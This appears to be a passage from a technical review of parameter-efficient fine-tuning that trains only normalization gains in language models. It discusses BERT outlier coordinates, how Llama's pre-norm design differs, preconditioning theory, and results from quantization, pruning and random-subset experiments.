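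ValizadehAslani and Liang used Fisher information to select which gains and biases to train. Before fine-tuning, they calculated it for every gain and bias in the norms after the feed-forward layers, then trained only the highest-ranked fraction. At 20%, that was about 9,800 parameters, not counting the output layer. Training small subsets lowered validation scores slightly on some tasks, including sentiment classification, and raised them on MRPC and RTE, two of the smaller GLUE datasets.

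The selected parameters didn't have to be specific to the task. In one version, ranking the parameters using the other seven tasks still gave good results on the eighth, so the same parameters may be useful for many tasks. But no run used a random subset of the norm parameters, so almost any subset of that size might have worked. The biases also had more Fisher information than the gains, so the selected subsets probably contained more biases, which Llama's norms don't have.

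The best-known experiments on decoder models don't show which layers' gains matter most, because they trained the norms in every block. Zhao and colleagues trained both norms in each block, and Lu and colleagues did the same when they trained GPT-2's norms along with other parts and froze the rest. Llama-2-7B would allow a comparison between subsets of equal size, because four natural subsets each contain exactly 131,072 gains: those before attention, those before the feed-forward layers, those in the first 16 blocks and those in the last 16.

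Training only the gains in the last 16 blocks is worth testing for a practical reason: the error signal wouldn't have to travel back through the lower half of the model. This would cut the computation in gain training by about a quarter and free much of the memory used for intermediate values. Training one norm in every block wouldn't provide either saving.

### Outlier coordinates

Setting a few of BERT's norm parameters to zero ruins the model. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) called a coordinate an outlier if the gain and bias of the norm after the feed-forward layer were both at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the blocks. They loosened this rule for BERT-large and for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

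BERT-base has two outliers among its 768 coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gains and biases of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 blocks, changing 48 parameters, and measured the model's loss when it filled in missing words. For comparison, they zeroed 48 randomly chosen norm parameters outside the outlier coordinates.

| Model | Numbers set to zero | Original loss | Random coordinates | Outliers |
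|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

In the paper's results, removing 48 parameters from RoBERTa increases its loss by almost a factor of 4. Removing the most damaging set of 24 raises the loss to 5.23, a factor of about 2.6. The paper's text attributes the almost fourfold increase to removing 24 parameters, and ValizadehAslani and Liang repeat this.

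Parameter size explains only part of the damage. In BERT-base, zeroing the 24 largest gains and their biases, in whatever blocks they occurred, raised the loss to 2.74, and zeroing the 24 largest biases and their gains raised it to 3.42. Zeroing the same two outlier coordinates in block after block changed the same number of parameters but raised the loss the most, to 4.53. Depth also mattered, since zeroing the outliers in only the last two blocks raised the loss to 2.67.

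Fine-tuned models were just as fragile. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both outliers in BERT-base after fine-tuning it on GLUE, its score fell by 44.1 points on sentence similarity and 32.3 on grammatical acceptability. But when they zeroed the outliers first and then fine-tuned the whole model, the other weights could largely make up for the missing coordinates, and the model scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the normal one on each task.

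These experiments don't show that gain training should focus on outliers. Setting a gain to zero changes it far more than training usually does, and it may be better not to train a coordinate that the whole model depends on. Comparing a run that trains all the gains except those at the outlier coordinates with a run that trains only those gains would test this directly.

### Why BERT's results may not carry over to Llama

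In BERT, a block computes

h ← Norm₁(h + Attention(h))

h ← Norm₂(h + FeedForward(h))

Each norm's output is the residual stream itself, so a changed gain affects every later layer, and changes in successive norms can compound. If training raises one coordinate's gain by 10% in ten successive norms, and the layers in between add little to that coordinate, it ends up about 2.6 times as large relative to the others. In Llama, the same ten changes make the coordinate 10% larger in the input to each of ten layers, but they don't directly rescale it in the stream.

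Zeroing a gain also has different effects. In BERT, setting a coordinate's gain and bias to zero erases it from the stream. Erasing a large coordinate can change all the others, because the next norm then divides by a different number. For example, the vector (9, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 4.6, so normalization without mean subtraction turns each 1 into 0.22. If an earlier norm has erased the 9, the root mean square is only 0.87 and each 1 becomes 1.15, about five times as large.

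In Llama, setting the matching gain to zero removes the 9 from the next layer's input. The other coordinates of that input are still 0.22, because the norm divides by the vector's size before it applies the gains. The 9 stays in the residual stream, so later layers can still read it.

Kovaleva and colleagues tested one pre-norm model, GPT-2, by disabling the weights through which the feed-forward layers write to a chosen coordinate, leaving the gains unchanged. Removing one coordinate this way raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and removing six raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, more than 300-fold. So GPT-2 also depends heavily on a few coordinates of the stream, but the experiment didn't measure how much it depends on their gains. The paper covers no RMSNorm model. Zeroing selected gains in a Llama model would test one without any training.

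The names of the norms can also mislead comparisons between BERT and Llama. BERT's norm after the feed-forward layer feeds the next block's attention layer, like Llama's norm before attention. BERT's norm after attention feeds the feed-forward layer. If the norm after the feed-forward layer really is the most important one in BERT, its closest equivalent in Llama is the norm before attention or, for the last block, the final norm.

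### Input norms and output norms

The question becomes more complicated in models that have more norms than Llama. The extra norms are all output norms in the sense of Wang and colleagues, so no linear map directly follows them:

| Norm | Kind | What its gains rescale | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | Input | What the query, key and value matrices read | Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Before feed-forward | Input | What the gate and up matrices read | Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
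| On queries and keys | Output | The coordinates that attention compares | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| After attention or feed-forward | Output | What the layer adds to the stream | Gemma 3 |

Gemma 3 normalizes each layer's output and then multiplies it by a vector of gains, so raising all of those gains by 10% makes the layer's contribution to the residual stream exactly 10% larger. Llama has no gain vector with such a simple effect.

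The gains in the query and key norms can also change how attention is distributed across tokens without changing the values it averages. Raising all the query gains by 10% multiplies every attention score by 1.1, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. In Llama, queries, keys and values share the same norm gains, so those gains can't adjust the scores separately from the values.

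With frozen weights, both kinds of gain change what the model can compute, so Wang and colleagues' theory doesn't show which kind is better to train. An experiment on Gemma 3 should test them separately. Training "all the norms" adjusts more kinds of gain in Gemma 3 than in Llama, so a better score in Gemma 3 might come entirely from the output norms.

### What sharing a gain vector might cost

Even in Llama, asking which norm matters most assumes that each norm needs only one gain vector. Wang and colleagues found that the query, key and value matrices grow and shrink at different rates during pretraining, so they proposed giving each matrix its own gains. They did the same for the gate and up matrices. In a 120-million-parameter Llama model, separate gains led to a lower pretraining loss than shared gains.

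This is only indirect evidence about gain training. Trainable weights could absorb the separate gains, but gain training freezes the weights, so sharing gains restricts what the model can learn.

Removing that restriction would add few parameters. Llama-2-7B would have 659,456 gains instead of 266,240. After training, each matrix's gains could be multiplied into its weights, so the result would run as an ordinary Llama model.

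Separate scales don't guarantee better results. (IA)³ scales keys and values independently but scored slightly below gain training in *PEFT-Bench*. However, it scales the outputs of the key and value matrices rather than their inputs, and it trains fewer parameters. A more direct test would give each matrix its own copy of the pretrained gains, train the copies independently, and compare this with ordinary gain training on the same data.

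## Why do so few parameters have so large an effect?

Researchers have offered several explanations for how training a quarter of a million gains can change what a 7-billion-parameter model does. Most seem plausible, and more than one could be true. We can distinguish them by comparing their predictions with the results of experiments that train a different small set of parameters.

### The reach of a single gain

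A gain affects every token and, through the next matrix, thousands of neuron inputs. Its gradient shows what this reach amounts to. For token t, let nⱼ(t) be the j-th normalized coordinate, and let δₖ(t) be the rate at which the loss L changes with the k-th output of the matrix W behind the norm. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂γⱼ = Σₜ nⱼ(t) · sⱼ(t), where sⱼ(t) = Σₖ Wₖⱼ · δₖ(t)

The signal sⱼ(t) is the error that travels back through column j of W. The gradient sums contributions from every token in the batch and every output that column j feeds. For a norm before attention in Llama-2-7B, column j feeds 12,288 outputs.

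The gradient of a single weight is ∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = γⱼ Σₜ nⱼ(t) · δₖ(t). Combining the two formulas gives

γⱼ · ∂L/∂γⱼ = Σₖ Wₖⱼ · ∂L/∂Wₖⱼ

A gain's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the weights in the column it scales. It is large when scaling the whole column up or down would reduce the loss, and close to zero when the weighted gradients cancel.

Contributions from different tokens can cancel too. Suppose nⱼ is 2 for one token and −1 for another, and the signals are −0.3 and −0.5. The contributions are −0.6 and 0.5, so the gradient is only −0.1. A larger gain would help the first token but hurt the second, and the small update does little for either.

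If reach were the main explanation, a small step in a gain should change the model far more than an equal step in one weight. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Take a gain of 1 and weights with a typical size of 0.02. Raising the gain by 0.01 moves the 12,288 outputs by a vector of length

0.01 × |nⱼ| × 0.02 × √12,288 ≈ 0.022 |nⱼ|

Raising one weight by 0.01 moves a single output by 0.01 |nⱼ|. The gain moves thousands of outputs, but each by a tiny amount, so by this measure its effect is only about twice as large. Adam-type optimizers take steps of similar size for both kinds of parameter, so they don't widen the difference much. Every weight in the matrix also acts on every token, so that doesn't set the gain apart.

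The direction of the change may matter more than its size. Changing a gain shifts the next layer's outputs along a column of its weight matrix, which pretraining has already shaped, while changing a single weight affects only one neuron's input.

### Faster pretraining

To measure how much gains help pretraining, Wang and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter Llama model with and without them. The model has 6 blocks and a width of 768, so it has only 9,984 gains. Training without them raised the final loss by about 0.028 and perplexity by about 2.8%. The model without gains needed about 1.4 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss.

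Nearly half of this difference came from the learning rate. The best peak learning rate was 0.004 for the model with gains and 0.002 for the model without them. When each model used its own best rate, the difference shrank to about 0.015.

The gains add no functions that the trainable weights couldn't represent by themselves, so the remaining benefit has to come from the course of training. Wang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model, in which a single linear map learns a target matrix W* by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights start at zero and the gains at 1. Let wⱼ be column j of the weights, aⱼ = γⱼwⱼ the effective column, and rⱼ = w*ⱼ − aⱼ the remaining error. Training changes the weights and the gain at the rates

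dwⱼ/dt = γⱼ rⱼ

dγⱼ/dt = wⱼᵀ rⱼ

By the product rule, the effective column then changes at the rate

daⱼ/dt = (γⱼ² I + wⱼwⱼᵀ) rⱼ

Without a gain, the rate would be just rⱼ. The matrix in brackets is a preconditioner, which changes how fast the error shrinks in different directions. Its first term comes from updating the weights and its second from updating the gain.

In this model, γⱼ² always equals 1 + ‖wⱼ‖². As a column grows, its gain grows too, and learning speeds up. Wang and colleagues call this self-amplifying and prove that the model with gains has a lower loss at every moment after the start.

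### What remains when the weights are frozen

Gain training sets dwⱼ/dt to zero, which removes the first term of the preconditioner. The following consequences are a derivation from Wang and colleagues' formulas and not a result in their paper. The effective column now changes at the rate

daⱼ/dt = wⱼ (wⱼᵀ rⱼ)

It can only move along wⱼ. The gain approaches its best value, γ*ⱼ = wⱼᵀw*ⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖², according to

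dγⱼ/dt = ‖wⱼ‖² (γ*ⱼ − γⱼ)

The squared length of the column therefore sets the speed. Any part of the error at right angles to the column stays forever.

For example, let wⱼ = (2, 0), w*ⱼ = (3, 1) and γⱼ = 1. The effective column starts at (2, 0), with an error of (1, 1). The best gain is 1.5, which brings the effective column to (3, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 1). Training the weights as well would remove both parts of the error.

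The theorem doesn't directly explain why gain training works. Its guarantee of faster learning depends on the term that freezing the weights removes. The theorem also starts with every weight at zero, and a model trained from there on its gains alone would learn nothing.

The frozen-weight formula suggests that gain training most readily changes coordinates that feed large weights in the pretrained model. An Adam-type optimizer would weaken this tendency because it largely removes differences in gradient size. The effective column would then change at a rate closer to proportional to its length than to its squared length.

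### Changes in feature size

Zhao and colleagues describe the move from text to images as domain adaptation and see the norms as the part of the model that adapts. The norms' gains might do this by correcting for features that are typically larger or smaller in the new data. RMSNorm fixes the overall size of each token's vector but not the typical size of an individual coordinate. If a coordinate is usually around 2 in the pretraining data and around 0.5 in the new data, multiplying its gain by 4 would bring it back to the size that the next layer's weights learned to handle.

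If this account is right, good gains depend mainly on feature statistics, so one could find them without labelled examples. Gain training should also help more when the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

The second prediction has little support. On DomainNet, norm training gave almost the same improvement whether or not the model had seen that group of styles in pretraining. The Fine-tuning Shift Ratio rests on an assumed link between data distance and norm change, so it isn't independent evidence. Restoring a feature's old size could even do harm. For example, a coordinate that responds to French words should be small in English text, so a larger gain would only amplify noise.

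Experiments on compressed models come closer to testing the first prediction. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and the rounding errors shift the sizes of features throughout the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Norm Tweaking*, repaired this damage by changing only the normalization parameters:

1. The original model generates 128 texts, which serve as the data for the adjustment.
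2. A standard method, GPTQ, quantizes the weights of one block.
3. An optimizer adjusts that block's norms until the mean and variance of each output coordinate are closer to those of the original block.
4. The procedure moves on to the next block.

The loss uses only the statistics of each coordinate, so it needs no labels and doesn't compare individual tokens. The table gives accuracy with 2-bit weights on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

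| Model | Original | Quantized | Norms adjusted | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 73.5 | 11.9 | 21.4 | 15% |
| LLaMA-65B | 79.1 | 57.2 | 67.5 | 47% |
| BLOOM-7B | 57.7 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 16% |
| BLOOM-176B | 67.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 55% |
| OPT-66B | 73.3 | 71.4 | 73.5 | all |
| GLM-130B | 69.4 | 67.6 | 69.4 | all |

The LLaMA models use RMSNorm, so their improvements of about 10 points come from gains alone. Correcting feature sizes can evidently help a lot, but it recovers all the lost accuracy only where the damage was slight. In LLaMA-7B, most of the damage remains, presumably because rounding destroyed distinctions that rescaling can't restore. With 4-bit weights there was less damage to repair, and the adjustment changed accuracy by between −0.03 and 2.4 points.

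Li and colleagues also warn that too much adjustment seriously harms the model, and they usually make only one pass over the texts. Their result shows that statistics are enough to guide a repair. Learning a new task requires information about which answers are wanted, which the statistics of the input don't contain.

### Choosing among existing features

Another explanation is that the pretrained model already computes the features the new task needs, and gain training only strengthens them and weakens the others. If so, how well gain training works should depend on whether the frozen layers contain suitable features.

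Frankle and colleagues' image networks with random weights show such a choice most clearly. When the researchers trained only the gains and biases, 27% of the gains in a 110-layer network and 33% in a 101-layer one ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% and 5% when they trained all the parameters. Setting the near-zero gains to exactly zero didn't affect accuracy, so training only the gains and biases had in effect switched those features off. It also reversed many others, leaving 25% of the gains in the 110-layer network negative.

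Accuracy also rose when networks had more features to choose from. On CIFAR-10, it increased from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866 layers, and making the 14-layer network 32 times as wide raised it to 73%. However, larger networks also have more gains to train, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more features.

Gain training can't switch features off to the same extent in pretrained transformers, because their gains often move very little. On COPA in the *PEFT-Bench* comparison, gain training practically matched LoRA although no gain could move by more than about 0.02. If gain training selects among features there, it does so by slightly rescaling thousands of features whose balance was already nearly right.

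Pruning is a more direct test because it removes features gradually. *PERP* (Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues, 2023) set the smallest weights of OPT language models to zero and then retrained various parts for 1,000 steps on ordinary web text. OPT uses LayerNorm, so its norms have both gains and biases. The table shows the 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better), which was 12.5 before pruning.

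| Retrained part | Share trained | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 15.6 | 265 | 7,252 |
| Norms | 0.013% | 13.6 | 17.2 | 58.1 |
| All biases | 0.034% | 13.6 | 16.6 | 37.2 |
| Everything | 100% | 13.4 | 15.6 | 26.9 |

Pruning half the weights left the model almost useless, but retraining just the norms brought its perplexity to within about 10% of what full retraining achieved. With 70% of the weights pruned, perplexity after norm retraining was more than twice as high as after full retraining. We'd expect this if norm training can rebalance surviving features but can't rebuild lost ones.

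Zimmer and colleagues found that retraining the unpruned model on the same data didn't help, so extra training on web text alone doesn't explain the pruned model's improvement. But the improvement doesn't distinguish well between choosing features and correcting their sizes. Removing half the weights also changes the size of the remaining signals, and a changed gain can compensate for that, as it can in a quantized model.

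Retraining the norms and biases together was also faster in the experiment. It ran at 8,100 tokens per second, compared with 5,300 for LoRA and 3,500 for full retraining. This speed advantage is larger than the number of matrix multiplications alone would give.

### Layer similarity and gradient variance

Zhao and colleagues suggest two more reasons for the success of norm tuning. One is that it makes the representations in different layers of a vision-language model less alike. They measured this by average cosine similarity and took a low value as a sign of expressive power. The table compares these similarities with total MME scores from the same paper, on the assumption that they belong to the broad variant, which also trains the connector, embeddings and output head.

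| Model | Similarity, norm tuning | Similarity, full fine-tuning | MME, norm tuning | MME, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 976 | 896 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.504 | 0.591 | 784 | 898 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.550 | 0.617 | 871 | 1,040 |

Norm tuning gives lower similarity on all three models, but a higher MME score only on Vicuna, where the difference in similarity is smallest. The caption scores fit the explanation better, since norm tuning leads on all three models. With only three models, neither pattern is strong evidence for or against a causal link.

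The comparison also omits how similar the models' layers were before the second stage of training. Norm tuning changes the language model much less than full fine-tuning does, so the low similarity measured after norm tuning may be close to the starting value. If so, full fine-tuning made the layers more alike, while norm tuning left their similarity roughly unchanged.

Calling low similarity "expressive power" is also confusing. Expressive power usually means the set of functions that training could reach, whereas similarity describes only the one model that a training run produced. Full fine-tuning can reach every function that norm training can, because it can leave the other parameters unchanged.

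The other proposed reason is that the gradients of the gains vary less during norm tuning than during full fine-tuning, as they did in the norm before attention in one of Vicuna's middle layers. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that connects small gradient variance with better generalization.

Full fine-tuning and norm tuning start from the same model, so their gains have identical gradients on the first batch. The gradients differ later because full fine-tuning also changes the weights around the normalization layers, which norm tuning mostly leaves fixed. This difference could occur whether the results are good or bad. Small gradients can also mean that a model is learning little.

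The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix doesn't settle this either. It shows that LayerNorm centers and shrinks the gradients that pass back through it, but this happens no matter which parameters one trains. The argument also relies on LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which is absent from RMSNorm, the normalization used in Vicuna and Llama. To show that similarity or gradient variance matters, one would have to change it deliberately, for example by adding a penalty for similar layers to full fine-tuning, and see whether the scores improve.

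### Random subsets of the same size

None of these arguments shows that the norms do better than any other small set of parameters. ValizadehAslani and Liang tested this by training 51,202 randomly chosen parameters of BERT-large, as many as in their norm-only run. They tried the same four learning rates for both. These are the GLUE test scores, multiplied by 100, with the smallest training sets first:

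| Task | Training examples | Norms | Random parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 68.2 | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 87.1 | 81.7 | 5.4 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 86.5 | 80.4 | 6.1 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 1.6 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 0.3 |
| MNLI, matched | 393,000 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 2.0 |
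| MNLI, mismatched | 393,000 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 1.5 |

Training the norms scored 3.5 points higher on average than training random parameters. The lead was 6.4 points on the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, but only 1.1 points on the rest. On the QQP validation set, training random parameters scored slightly higher, 83.9 against 83.6.

Scattered weights seem able to learn most of these tasks too, but they need more data or more training steps. On RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, they learned very little. This fits the idea that the norms are easier to train, though Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case.

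The norm-only run also trained the 2,050 parameters of the new output layer. If the random parameters in the comparison run were chosen from the whole model, they would have included almost none of these, and the rest of the output layer would have kept its random starting values. In that case, the true advantage of training the norms would be smaller than the comparison suggests.

Frankle and colleagues found a much larger difference in their random image networks. They trained two randomly chosen weights per channel (a feature map in an image network) instead of the channel's gain and bias. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17 to 21 points, according to the paper, though its headline figures for the 866-layer network differ by 26 points. On ImageNet, top-five accuracy never rose above 4%, compared with 32% for the gains and biases. To match the gains and biases, they had to train 8 to 16 random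 weights per channel.

The choice of which parameters to train probably matters much more in a random network than in BERT because their frozen features differ. A random network needs large changes before it does anything useful. Scaling or turning off whole features is an efficient way to make those changes, while altering a few weights barely changes a random feature. BERT's features are already close to what many tasks need, so small adjustments in many different places can be enough.

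### Are gains special?

Training other parameters can work about as well as training the gains. In the pruned OPT model, training the biases worked about as well as training the norms when up to half the weights were removed, and better beyond that. With half the weights removed from the 30-billion-parameter version, perplexity was 12.6 after training the biases and 12.5 after training the norms. A version of LoRA that keeps the pruned weights at zero reached 11.8, but it trained about 66 times as many parameters as there are in the norms.

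The two small sets, biases and norm parameters, also overlap. The number of trained biases matches OPT's architecture only if it includes the norms' biases, which are half of the norm parameters. These shared biases could account for part of both results, and Llama has no such biases. Training only the gains of a pruned OPT model would show how much of the repair depends on the norms' biases. In BERT, training biases alone did better than training gains alone, while in *PEFT-Bench*, gains, added biases and (IA)³ scales had average scores within a point of one another.

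Other parameter sets fail despite being much larger. Zimmer and colleagues found that retraining only OPT's output head or only its embedding table hardly repaired the pruned model, although the embedding table of the 2.7-billion-parameter version has about 129 million parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the norms. Pruning had damaged every block, and changing only one end of the network couldn't make up for that. The BERT experiments are consistent with this, since training one norm in every block worked better than training both norms in half the blocks.

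On this evidence, gains work well because they are spread through the whole depth of the model and each one adjusts a whole feature. Biases share both properties. Individual weights scattered through the model have only the first, and they do worse mainly when data are scarce or the network starts without useful features. Gains aren't uniquely powerful, but they are convenient in Llama because they are the only parameters of this kind that the model already has.

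Rotating a Llama model's coordinate system before gain training, without changing the model's function, would show how much the features matter. The rotated model would have the same number of gains in the same positions, and each gain would affect as many weights as before, but would scale a mixture of the old coordinates. If gain training worked equally well on the rotated model, its large effect would have to come from the number and position of the gains. If it worked much worse, that would be strong evidence that gain training depends on the particular coordinates that pretraining produced.
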